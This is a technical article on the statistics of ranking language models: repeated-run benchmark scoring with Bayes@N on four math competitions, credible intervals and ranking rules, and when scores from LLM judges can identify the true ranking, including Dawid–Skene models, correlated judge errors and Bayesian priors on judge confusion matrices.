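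*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested a prior of this kind on real models. The prior came from one answer per question under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word, and was applied to ordinary runs with random word choice. With one ordinary run, the prior made the rankings vary less between repetitions on all four benchmarks, by 16% to 52%. The rankings became more accurate on three benchmarks and less accurate on the hardest one, where the greedy and ordinary rankings agreed least. When the four benchmarks were pooled, the prior lowered agreement with the reference ranking from 0.865 to 0.786 on Kendall's τ, a scale on which 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Hariri and colleagues sensibly advise checking on a small pilot sample whether greedy and ordinary outputs agree, though an evaluator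 with enough runs for a good check has less need of the prior.

### Four mathematics competitions

Both studies use the same real data. Twenty open-weight model configurations, the largest with about 32 billion parameters, were tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (the Harvard–MIT tournament) and BrUMO 2025 (Brown University's olympiad). Each set has 30 questions, with the two AIME papers from each year combined. Each configuration answered every question 80 times, which produced 192,000 answers and took 7,445 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

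No one knows the true ranking of real models, so Hariri and colleagues used the order by average accuracy over all 80 runs as the reference. They then drew 100,000 resamplings of the runs and counted the runs needed for the order of 11 models to match the reference and stop changing. On HMMT, Bayes@N needed 44.2 runs on average and the best version of Pass@k needed about 69.5. On BrUMO, the averages were 27.1 and about 48.5. On the two AIME sets, Pass@k often failed to settle within 80 runs. The slowest resamplings with Bayes@N took 75 runs on AIME 2024, 78 on HMMT and 68 on BrUMO, and on AIME 2025 some never settled.

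The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pass@k, because the reference ranks models by average accuracy, while Pass@k measures the probability of at least one success in k attempts. A model that always solves one half of the questions and never the other has the same average accuracy as a model that solves each question half the time, but their average probabilities of at least one success in eight attempts are 0.5 and 0.996. If real models differ in this way, Pass@k won't match the reference however many runs there are. Bayes@N and a plain average produce identical orders, so the results also give no reason to prefer Bayes@N for the order itself.

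A stable order is a strict criterion, because a single swap between two nearly equal models breaks it. After 10 runs, the Bayes@N ranking already had a Kendall's τ above 0.90 on every benchmark, which means that about 95% of pairs were in the same order as in the reference. Most of the remaining runs are needed to separate models with similar scores, so the number required depends heavily on which models are compared. On AIME 2025, the average number of runs needed to reach a stable order ranged from under 2 to 79 across different sets of five models, and was at least 76 for every set of 15.

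A ranking that allows ties needs fewer runs. At the 95% level, the 20 configurations occupy 11 distinct places on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the other two benchmarks. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking is alone in first on all four. On AIME 2025, the configurations ranked 7th to 11th by average accuracy share a single place. Even 80 runs, far more than most evaluators can pay for, do not produce a complete ranking of these models.

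### The interval describes these questions only

Suppose that a model answers 30 questions 8 times each. It gets half of them right in all 8 runs and the other half right in 4 of 8, for an average of 0.75. The posterior mean probability of a right answer is 9/10 on the first kind of question and 5/10 on the second, so

σ² = 15 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (30² × 11) ≈ 0.000515

and σ is about 0.023. An evaluator who treats the 30 questions as a sample from a larger pool would instead look at how much the question averages differ. Half of them are 1 and half are 0.5, which gives a standard error of about 0.046, twice as large.

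The smaller figure is the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, and the larger one is the uncertainty about generalized accuracy. If the same pattern held over 80 runs, σ would fall to about 0.007, but the standard error for the larger pool would still be 0.046. The Bayes@N interval would then be far too narrow for generalized accuracy.

In the example, the uniform priors also pull the posterior mean down to 0.70, so the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.74 and excludes the observed average of 0.75. If the model's true probabilities were exactly 1 and 0.5 on the two kinds of question, only about 35% of such intervals would contain the true average of 0.75, even though the quantity being estimated is the average over these questions alone. Hariri and colleagues give a conversion that largely fixes this. It centres the interval on the plain average and multiplies σ by (1 + C + N)/N, here 10/8.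 The interval then runs from 0.69 to 0.81, and about 98% of intervals built this way would contain 0.75.

The AIME results suggest that the choice of questions can reverse the order of models. AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B ranked above OpenThinker2-32B, Light-R1-14B and FuseO1, a merged 32-billion-parameter model, on the 2025 questions, but below all three on the 2024 questions. In both years the difference passed the 95% threshold after 80 runs. The cause may be the luck of which problems came up, or something specific to one year, such as 2024 problems in a model's training data. Either way, a buyer who relied on one year's intervals would have been confident in an order that the other year reversed.

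Repeated runs cannot detect systematic mistakes in grading either. In the 2026 study, Hariri and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring the answers of 11 models. One scheme used the verdicts of a small verifier model instead of the answer key. With the four benchmarks pooled, this scheme was the most repeatable: its ranking from a single run had a Kendall's τ of 0.897 with its ranking from 80 runs. It also agreed least with the ranking by correct answers, at 0.824. An evaluator who saw only the verifier's scores could take the stable ranking for an accurate one.

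### When to declare a winner

In the introduction to *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri and colleagues propose a simple rule, which is not to declare a winner while two credible intervals overlap. Later in the paper they use a better criterion, the posterior of the difference between the two scores. If both posteriors are roughly bell-shaped, the evaluator computes

z = |μ_A − μ_B| / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

and reads off the probability that the model with the higher μ really is better. A z of 1.645 corresponds to 95%.

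The overlap rule is much stricter than it looks. If two models have the same σ, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92σ, where z is 2.77 and the probability that the leader is better is 99.7%. At a gap of 3σ the intervals still overlap, although that probability is already 98%. Because σ falls with the square root of the number of runs, separating the intervals takes about 2.8 times as many runs as reaching a 95% probability that the leader is better.

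The overlap rule's strictness has some value when there are many comparisons. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If all the models were equally good, a z threshold of 1.645 would separate about 19 pairs by chance, and the overlap rule would separate about one. But an evaluator who wants this protection can raise the z threshold instead, which makes the level of protection explicit.

For generalized accuracy, the overlap rule can fail badly because it doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. Suppose model A is the model in the example above, and model B also gets the first 15 questions right every time but gets the other 15 right in only 2 runs of 8. The intervals for the larger pool are about 0.66 to 0.84 for A and 0.49 to 0.76 for B, which overlap considerably. But B is never ahead of A on any question. The average difference is 0.125, with a standard error of 0.023, so A's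 lead is more than five standard errors. Most of the width of the separate intervals comes from the difference between easy and hard questions, which affects both models alike and cancels when their scores are subtracted. Wang recommends paired comparison for this reason.

The competition results use z to decide ties, but only between neighbours in the order, so models can tie despite strong evidence that one is better. If A leads B with a z of 1.5, B leads C with a z of 1.5, and all three have the same σ, then all three share a place. But A leads C with a z of 3, so A is better than C with 99.9% probability. A rank interval for each model, computed from posterior draws, would keep this information.

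### Ranking by a lower bound

Evaluators who would rather miss a good model than pick an overrated one can rank models by a low quantile of the posterior instead of the mean. The 2026 study by Hariri and colleagues includes this rule among 72 ranking methods, with the 5% quantile, μ − 1.645σ, as the score.

With a single run per question, the rule did exactly as well as ranking by the mean, because all models have the same σ. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the bracket in the variance formula for a single run is 2/9 for every question, whether or not the model got it right. Subtracting a multiple of σ therefore doesn't change the order. The two orders were also identical when all 80 runs of the four benchmarks were pooled.

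The rule can affect the ranking in between, though not always in a desirable way. Suppose two models each average 0.5 over 8 runs of 30 questions. One gets the same 15 questions right every time, and the other gets each question right half the time. Their lower bounds are 0.473 and 0.455, so the steadier model ranks first, although neither is more accurate. The rule makes more sense when the models have different numbers of runs and the evaluator doesn't want a model to win because of a few lucky runs.

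A lower bound had more effect in a Rasch model, which predicts success from the difference between a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty. In that model, the lower bound made rankings from a single run somewhat more repeatable. Agreement with the order by accuracy was practically the same as for a plain average.

### Placing a new model among known ones

Many users only want to know roughly where a new model stands among models they already know. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, estimate a model's position from a few dozen questions. They chose six OpenAI models as anchors, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, and ran each 10 times on 50 questions. The anchors' success rates, which ranged from 14% to 82%, divide the scale into seven intervals.

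The prior probability that a new model belongs in an interval is proportional to the interval's width, so a new model has a 14% prior chance of being worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo and an 18% chance of being better than o1. The method assumes that a model between two anchors answers each question correctly with a probability halfway between theirs. If the lower anchor solves a question 20% of the time and the upper one 60%, a right answer multiplies the weight of that interval by 0.4 and a wrong answer by 0.6. Multiplying these factors over all questions and rescaling gives a posterior probability for each interval.

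With all 50 questions, the method put DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most likely interval for each of five test models still had a probability of at least 65%. With 10 or fewer, the results became ambiguous. Because the method uses which questions a model solved, it can also separate models with the same score. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both got 65% of the 20 questions right, but the method placed them differently.

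Xiao and colleagues present such separations as superior discrimination, but a method can separate two models without putting them in the right order. The probabilities are also likely to be too confident. The calculation treats the anchors' success rates as known, although a rate of 50% measured in 10 runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points. It also assumes that the same questions are hard for all models. A new model with unusual strengths may therefore fit none of the intervals well, but the rescaling will still make the probabilities add up to 1. A more direct test would be to hold out one of the six anchors and check whether the method returns it to its correct position.

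## When judge scores determine the true ranking, and when they cannot

Suppose an evaluator could run every candidate on unlimited questions and have an LLM judge score every answer. The evaluator would then know exactly how often the judge gives each candidate each score, with no uncertainty due to chance. Any remaining doubt about the candidates' true order would be epistemic, and Vossler and colleagues ask when the score frequencies are enough to determine that order.

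### The simplex picture

On a scale from 1 to M, let π₁, π₂ and so on be the shares of a candidate's answers that deserve each score. Column m of the judge's confusion matrix, written cₘ, lists the probabilities with which the judge gives each score to an answer that deserves m. The distribution of scores the candidate receives is then a mixture of the judge's columns:

γ = π₁c₁ + π₂c₂ + … + π_Mc_M

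The evaluator observes γ and wants the average true score, π₁ + 2π₂ + … + Mπ_M, but knows neither the shares nor the columns.

The set of all possible score distributions is called a probability simplex. With two score levels, it is a line segment from "always fails" to "always passes". With three, it is a triangle whose corners are the distributions where every score is 1, every score is 2 or every score is 3. Each column of the judge's confusion matrix is also a score distribution, so the three columns form the corners of a smaller triangle inside this one. Every candidate's score distribution lies within the smaller triangle, and it is closer to c₃, the column for answers that deserve a 3, when more of the candidate's answers deserve a 3.

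If we lay a flat sheet at a height of 1 above c₁, 2 above c₂ and 3 above c₃, its height above each candidate is that candidate's average true score. Ranking the candidates means comparing these heights. Averaging the judge's scores amounts to laying the sheet at the same three heights above the corners of the large triangle instead. This gives the right averages only if the judge's scores average out to the true score at every level. The evaluator can see where the candidates lie but not where the judge's triangle is, so the evaluator doesn't know how the correct sheet tilts.

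### What constancy requires

Using one triangle for all candidates assumes constancy. Vossler and colleagues distinguish strong constancy, in which the judge's confusion matrix is the same for every candidate, from moderate constancy, in which it may differ when the judge grades its own answers. In their experiments, they treat a whole model family as "self", so Claude 3.5 Haiku does not judge other Claude models.

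A judge can violate constancy without favouring any candidate. Suppose two candidates each answer 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and the judge passes 90% of right answers to easy questions but only 60% of right answers to hard ones. If the better candidate gets 45 easy and 30 hard questions right, the judge passes 78% of its right answers. If the weaker candidate gets 45 easy and 5 hard questions right, the judge passes 87%. The judge's confusion matrix differs between the candidates, to the disadvantage of the better one, even though the judge treats the same kind of answer in the same way. Vossler and colleagues analyse difficulty levels or subjects separately to reduce this problem, which helps as long as the answers within each group are about equally hard to grade.

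The theory also assumes that the judge becomes less likely to give the lowest score as the true score rises, which rules out a judge that grades backwards. This is a weak assumption, and a judge that makes many errors can meet it.

### Two levels: the order survives

When answers are only right or wrong, we can go back to the pass rate p, the true accuracy θ, and the probabilities q₁ and q₀ that the judge passes a right answer and fails a wrong one. Under strong constancy, q₁ and q₀ are the same for candidates A and B, so subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

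p_A − p_B = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)(θ_A − θ_B)

The first bracket is positive for any judge that passes right answers more often than wrong ones. The candidate with the higher pass rate from even one such judge therefore has the higher accuracy, which proves the first part of Vossler and colleagues' Theorem 1.

Suppose a judge passes 67% of model A's answers and 61% of model B's. If it passes 85% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, the true accuracies are 70% for A and 60% for B. If it passes 75% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones, they are 80% and 65%. A is ahead in both cases, by 10 points in the first and 15 in the second.

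The scores don't generally determine the size of the gap in accuracy. Because the first bracket can't exceed 1, a judge with constant error rates can't make the gap look larger than it is, so A leads by at least 6 points. The lead could be as large as 100 points, since a judge that passes 67% of right answers and 61% of wrong ones would produce the same pass rates if A were always right and B always wrong. The scores determine the accuracies themselves only in the extreme case where the judge passes everything from one candidate and nothing from another, because constant error rates then imply that the judge is perfect.

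The scores also can't rule out a judge that grades backwards. If A's accuracy were 0.30 and B's 0.40, a judge that passes 25% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones would also give pass rates of 0.67 and 0.61. The evaluator has to rule this out from other knowledge, such as a few answers with known grades.

In the multiple-choice experiments of Vossler and colleagues, judges could abstain, which adds a third possible verdict but no third true score. The judge's confusion matrix therefore has only two columns, and under constancy all candidates lie on the line segment between them, in their true order. This gives the evaluator a partial check on constancy, because three candidates that clearly do not lie on one line cannot all share the same confusion matrix. Pass-or-fail verdicts do not allow this check, since any set of pass rates fits on a segment.

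### Judges that are also candidates

If judges may favour themselves, the evaluator has to discard the scores they give themselves, so no judge's remaining scores cover every candidate. Two judges and at least four candidates are still enough to recover the full order, provided both judges satisfy moderate constancy and neither grades backwards (Theorem 1, second part).

Suppose models J and K are both judges and candidates, and that X and Y are candidates only. Both judges grade X and Y, which can serve as fixed points on a common scale, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. For any other candidate Z that a judge can grade fairly,

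(p_Z − p_X) / (p_Y − p_X) = (θ_Z − θ_X) / (θ_Y − θ_X)

because the judge's error rates cancel. Let judge J pass 85% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, and K 75% and 35%. J passes 55% of X's answers, 67% of Y's and 61% of K's. K passes 55% of X's answers, 63% of Y's and 61% of J's. The two judge models have the same pass rate, 61%, but on the common scale K is halfway from X to Y and J is three quarters of the way. J is therefore the better candidate. (The true accuracies here are 0.50 for X, 0.70 for Y, 0.60 for K and 0.65 for J.)

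The method fails if X and Y are equally accurate, because the scale between them then has no length. With only one shared candidate, an evaluator could tell whether J and K were each better or worse than that candidate, but couldn't compare J with K if both were better.

### Without constancy

Theorem 4 in the work of Vossler and colleagues states what a pass-or-fail judge with different error rates for different candidates must do to preserve their order whatever their accuracies are. For each pair of neighbours in the true ranking, three conditions must hold:

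- The judge passes the better candidate's right answers at least as often as the worse candidate's right answers.
- It passes the better candidate's wrong answers at least as often as the worse candidate's wrong answers.
- It passes the better candidate's right answers more often than the worse candidate's wrong answers.

If one of the first two comparisons is a tie, the judge must also do better than guessing on one of the two candidates. The difference in pass rates is a linear function of the two accuracies, so we can prove this by checking only the extreme cases in which both candidates are always wrong, both are always right, or the better one is always right and the worse one always wrong.

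A judge that applies different standards to different candidates can therefore be trusted to rank them correctly only if it is never more lenient to the worse one, even on wrong answers. An evaluator without true scores could hardly check this, because it requires knowing which candidate is better.

The theorem covers every possible pair of accuracies, however, and a biased judge can still rank a particular pair correctly if their accuracies are far enough apart. Suppose the judge passes 85% of right answers from both candidates, but 25% of A's wrong answers and 35% of B's. If A's accuracy is 0.70, its pass rate is 0.67. B's pass rate is higher only if B's accuracy is above 0.64. In this case, ten points of extra leniency towards B's wrong answers can hide a true lead for A of up to about six points, but not a larger one.

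### Three levels: a reversal

With three score levels, the true order of the candidates can depend on the judge's error rates even if those rates are the same for every candidate. Suppose the judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 with frequencies 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 to candidate C, and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 to candidate D. Both have an average observed score of 2.00. The judge makes no mistakes on answers that deserve a 1 or a 3, and it gives a 2 to 75% of the answers that deserve a 2. We don't know whether it scores the other 25% mostly too high or mostly too low.

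| How the judge scores answers that deserve a 2 | True average of C | True average of D |
|---|---|---|
| Generous: 5% get a 1, 75% get a 2, 20% get a 3 | 1.96 | 1.92 |
| Harsh: 20% get a 1, 75% get a 2, 5% get a 3 | 2.04 | 2.08 |

In this example, only answers that deserve a 2 receive one. C's share of such answers is therefore 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, and D's is about 53%. The generous judge adds 0.15 points to these answers on average, which inflates C's average by 0.04 and D's by 0.08, so C is better. The harsh judge lowers the averages by the same amounts, so D is better. Both judges satisfy strong constancy, and neither grades backwards.

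This can happen even when the observed averages are not tied. If the judge gave C scores of 1, 2 and 3 with frequencies 0.39, 0.20 and 0.41, C's observed average would be 0.02 higher than D's, but C would still be worse than D under the harsh judge.

The proof of Theorem 2 generalizes this kind of example. It starts from an imperfect judge and two candidates with equal true averages, one with more 1s and 3s and the other with more 2s. Vossler and colleagues show that moving the judge's columns slightly in one direction puts one candidate ahead, and moving them in the opposite direction puts the other ahead. The observed score distributions stay the same, so the evaluator can't tell these cases apart however many answers the judge scores.

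Theorem 2 proves that such candidates exist, but other pairs can still be ranked. Suppose the judge scores one candidate (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and another (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). The second candidate has the higher true average under every confusion matrix that satisfies the two assumptions. Vossler and colleagues make the same point about candidates with very different scores.

More varied candidates also help determine the ranking, because every candidate must lie inside the judge's triangle. If the judge gave another candidate a 2 on 90% of its answers, at least one of the judge's columns would have to put 90% or more on that score, which would rule out both judges in the table. The ranking is most uncertain when candidates get similar scores, which is also when chance is most likely to change their order in a finite benchmark.

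Counting 2s and 3s as passes does not restore the safer two-level case here, because constancy no longer holds. The generous judge passes 95% of the answers that deserve a 2 and all of those that deserve a 3, so its pass rate for good answers depends on a candidate's mix of 2s and 3s.

### What agreement between judges can reveal

Theorem 2 holds for any number of judges, but only if the evaluator looks at each judge's score distribution separately. Judges usually score the same answers, so the evaluator also knows how often they agree.

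Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use this information. They studied errors in patient records for which nobody knew the true entries. Their model assumes that observers err independently given the true answer, so good observers agree with each other more often than poor ones.

In the two-level example, suppose three judges with equal error rates each pass 67% of A's answers. If they pass 85% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, A's accuracy is 0.70, and all three will pass the same answer about 43% of the time. If they pass 75% and 35%, A's accuracy is 0.80, and all three will pass the same answer about 35% of the time. With enough answers, the evaluator can use this difference to tell which accuracy is correct.

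Determining a single candidate's accuracy from judge scores takes at least three judges. Two pass-or-fail judges produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns (the candidate's accuracy and two error rates per judge). Three judges provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Equal counts don't guarantee a unique solution, but Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to give conditions that do. For three judges that use the same M-level scale as the true scores, with M of two or more, it is enough that every true score occurs and that no column of a judge's confusion matrix is a weighted combination of the others.

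The solution is unique except for the names of the classes, a problem known as label swapping. Agreement among judges can separate the answers into groups without showing which group is "right". *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to LLM judges, names the groups by their agreement with the majority vote. Assuming that judges do not grade backwards would also determine which group is which.

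If constancy holds, two judges can be enough. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, studied two medical tests applied to two populations with different rates of disease. If the tests' errors are independent and their error rates are the same in both populations, the results determine all the error rates and both rates of disease. Two candidates with different accuracies can take the place of the two populations. The theorem used by Allman and colleagues extends the argument to three levels, because under constancy the candidate's identity can serve as the third observer. In the example of C and D, a second judge with independent errors and an informative confusion matrix would therefore determine which candidate is better.

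Vossler and colleagues know that judges' scores are correlated but deliberately don't model the joint patterns. They argue that doing so would make the analysis more complex, require further constancy assumptions and risk a wrong model. They add that it would not change their identifiability results, but this is true only because those results already leave out agreement between judges. They conclude that rankings on three or more levels are not identifiable without additional prior knowledge, even with infinite data. This is correct if independent errors, which are a strong assumption, count as prior knowledge.

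The choice also affects the Bayesian model that Vossler and colleagues fit. In the Dawid–Skene model, all the judges' scores for an answer depend on one shared true score. Vossler and colleagues instead average over the true score separately for each judge, which discards the information in the judges' agreement. It also treats two scores of one answer as if they came from different answers, which tends to make the posterior too narrow. They state that for right-or-wrong scores this posterior converges on both the true ranking and the true accuracies. It can converge on the ranking, but not in general on the accuracies, because they are not identifiable and, as Allman and colleagues point out, no method can converge on a quantity that is not identifiable. For example, accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60 fit pass rates of 0.67 and 0.61 no better than accuracies of 0.80 and 0.65 do.

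### How independent are LLM judges?

The case for ignoring agreement is much stronger if LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, and they do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The judges chose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

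n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

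Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found less independence among judges than in the panel of ten. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people disagreed on many items too. But the judges were also equivalent to about two independent ones on a task of choosing the better response, where this explanation is less likely.

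On the first set of sentences, the panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, neither the Dawid–Skene method nor weighting judges by their accuracy closed more than 11% of this kind of gap. Kohli's test shows that the independence assumption behind Dawid–Skene fails badly, but it does not show directly how wrong a ranking would be, because it concerns the labels of individual items rather than the order of candidates.

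Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues confirm the pattern for accurate models, but in their data strong judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of automatic grader, including on scales with several levels. It suggests a shared tendency to avoid top scores as one possible cause. A bias of that kind can reverse a ranking on a three-level scale.

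Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong judges and those of the small open-weight ones. Under constancy, two judges with independent errors are enough to determine the true ranking, so a pair of one strong and one weak judge comes closer to the required conditions than a panel of strong judges. None of these studies tested whether such a pair recovers a ranking on three levels.

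### What happens if the independence assumption is wrong

Correlated errors make judges look better than they are. Suppose the three judges from the earlier example, which each pass 67% of A's answers, pass 75% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, with errors correlated at about 0.26. They can produce every combination of verdicts exactly as often as independent judges that pass 85% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. An evaluator who assumed independence would then overrate the judges and put A's accuracy at 0.70 when it is 0.80. A correlation of 0.26 is well within the range that Hossain and colleagues measured.

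The same thing has happened outside AI. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes three hearing tests given to 666 people. A model of the Dawid–Skene type estimated from the tests' agreement that one of them wrongly flagged 12.9% of people with normal hearing, but comparison with a reliable reference test gave 40.1%. In another case, researchers asked 954 university graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The model estimated that about 2% of those who had would deny it when asked directly, but university records put the figure at 26%. People who forgot or hid a bad grade presumably did so in all three answers.

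Spencer explains the pattern with a result by John Uebersax. The model infers a hidden division of the cases that accounts for the observers' agreement, but this may not be the division between true and false. For LLM judges, it might be between answers that sound right and answers that don't. If the judges' verdicts depend on correctness only through how the answers sound, and the judges do better than guessing at telling these two groups apart, the estimated error rates can't be higher than the real ones and will usually be lower.

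Torrance (1994), in a thesis on diagnostic tests, found that when some observers share errors and others don't, the method usually underestimates the error rates of the dependent observers and overestimates those of the independent ones. An evaluator with four LLM judges that share errors and one that doesn't could therefore trust the independent judge least.

We can use the verdicts without assuming that the judges' errors are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) computes every set of judge accuracies logically consistent with the observed verdicts, including sets with correlated errors. This avoids false precision but usually leaves many possibilities. Human grades for a sample of answers would narrow them down, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a sample to measure shared errors before relying on a panel of judges.

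### What a posterior does when the data leave a question open

A Bayesian analysis gives an answer even when the ranking is not identifiable. In *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models* (2015), the statistician Paul Gustafson separates the parameters that the data can determine from those they cannot. As data accumulate, the posterior for the first group concentrates on the true values. The posterior for the second group approaches its prior distribution conditional on those values.

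In the example of C and D, suppose that the judge is either the generous or the harsh one in the table, and that an evaluator gives the generous judge a prior probability of 70%. With a uniform prior on each candidate's true-score distribution, the observed scores are equally likely under either judge. As the judge scores more answers, the posterior probability that C is better therefore approaches 70% and stays there.

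This accurately reflects the evaluator's uncertainty, but it affects coverage. If the evaluator had given the generous judge a prior probability of 97%, the 95% rank interval for C would, with unlimited data, contain only first place. Its coverage would be 100% if the judge were generous and zero if the judge were harsh. Averaged over judges drawn from the prior, coverage would be 97%, consistent with the general guarantee for average coverage. But an evaluator has only one judge, and more data will not bring the coverage for that judge to 95%.

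Even with a vague prior, a credible interval can exclude the true value. Candidates A and B had pass rates of 0.67 and 0.61, which are compatible with any true gap from 6 to 100 points. One vague prior is uniform on both candidates' accuracies and on the judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers, with the restriction that the judge passes right answers more often. Under this prior, with unlimited data, the middle 95% of the posterior for the gap runs from about 8 to 75 points. If the judge is excellent, passing 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the true gap is 6.7 points and the interval always misses it. The order of A and B is still identifiable, and the posterior probability that A is better is 100%.

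Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove more generally that, in large samples, the shortest credible sets leave out some values that fit the data, whereas confidence sets must cover all of them. They recommend reporting the credible interval together with the full range of values that fit the data and the part of the prior that the data cannot change.

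## How priors express assumptions about LLM judges

When the judges' scores fit more than one true ranking, the posterior depends on how plausible each ranking is under the prior. Vossler and colleagues express their assumptions about judges in two priors. One describes how accurately a judge grades, and the other describes how much its grading may differ from candidate to candidate. Each prior has a setting that the evaluator can adjust to see whether the ranking changes.

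### The probability of the observed scores

The model uses the mixture formula from the simplex picture. On a three-level scale, the probability that a judge gives score s to a candidate's answer is

P(s) = π₁c₁(s) + π₂c₂(s) + π₃c₃(s)

where the π's are again the candidate's true-score shares and the c's come from the columns of the judge's confusion matrix. Adding up the possible true scores also has a practical advantage. Vossler and colleagues fit the model with Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics that can't sample unknown whole numbers such as a true score. Stan's *Latent Discrete Parameters*, a chapter of its documentation, shows how to sum over such unknowns instead.

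Multiplying these probabilities over all questions, judges and candidates gives the likelihood, the probability of all the observed scores given the shares and confusion matrices. The product leaves out scores that a judge gave to its own model family. In the main experiments, the judges are Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so only GPT-4o mini's scores count for the Claude candidates and only Haiku's for the OpenAI candidates. Both judges' scores count for candidates from other companies.

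The likelihood used by Vossler and colleagues ignores agreement between judges. The standard Dawid–Skene formula, given in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), multiplies the judges' probabilities for each possible true score before adding them up, and the difference can be large. Suppose 30% of a candidate's answers deserve a 1, 30% a 2 and 40% a 3, and two judges each give a 3 to 10%, 30% and 79% of these answers, respectively. Under Dawid–Skene, both judges give the same answer a 3 about 28% of the time. Under the likelihood of Vossler and colleagues, they do so 19% of the time, which is the square of each judge's overall rate of 44%.

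The 28% figure is based on the assumption that errors are independent, which *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures. But ignoring agreement between judges can also understate the sampling error. If two judges always gave the same score, the likelihood would count every answer twice, and the estimated sampling error would be too small by a factor of about 1.4.

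Stan fits the model by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws values from the posterior by simulating a particle moving across a surface that is lowest at the most probable values. Vossler and colleagues ran four of these simulations, called chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps followed by 1,000 steps that they kept. This took less than a minute on a laptop. Each draw contains a set of shares for every candidate, which can be used to compute the candidates' average true scores and rank them.

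### The judge-quality prior

The prior on a judge's confusion matrix starts with c₁, the column for answers that deserve a 1, and builds each later column from the one before by moving probability along the arrows of a graph. Each entry has arrows to the same score and all higher scores in the next column, but none to lower scores. The weights on the arrows leaving an entry add up to 1.

Suppose that the judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the true score is 1. Let the outgoing weights be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) from the first entry and (0.7, 0.3) from the second. The third entry can only pass its probability on to score 3. The column for a true score of 2 is then:

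- Score 1: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- Score 2: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Score 3: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.30

The same step gives the column for a true score of 3. Weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) from the first entry and (0.3, 0.7) from the second produce a column of about (0.01, 0.20, 0.79).

As the true score rises, probability never moves to a lower score, so the judge can't become more likely to give the lowest score. This rules out swapped labels, where the model treats bad answers as good and good answers as bad. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a judge that fails 65% of wrong answers can fail at most 65% of right ones.

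On longer scales, the graph is stricter than the theory requires. The theory restricts only the lowest score, but the arrows also prevent the chance of the highest score from falling as answers improve. For example, suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) to answers that deserve a 1, and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) to answers that deserve a 2. It gives the better answers fewer 1s, as the theory requires, but also fewer 3s, so the graph can't produce it. A judge might behave this way if it sometimes gives full marks to confident nonsense but rarely to a solid answer with a visible gap.

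The arrow weights are themselves unknown and have Dirichlet priors. For the first entry of the first column, the parameters are

(1, 1 + ρβmax, 1)

and for the first entry of the second column they are (1, 1, 1 + ρβmax). The larger parameter belongs to the arrow that leads to the correct score. The second entries use the last two parameters of the same lists. The evaluator chooses βmax, and each judge has its own ρ, which can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. This is the hyperprior: the analysis averages over judges of different quality, up to a limit set by βmax.

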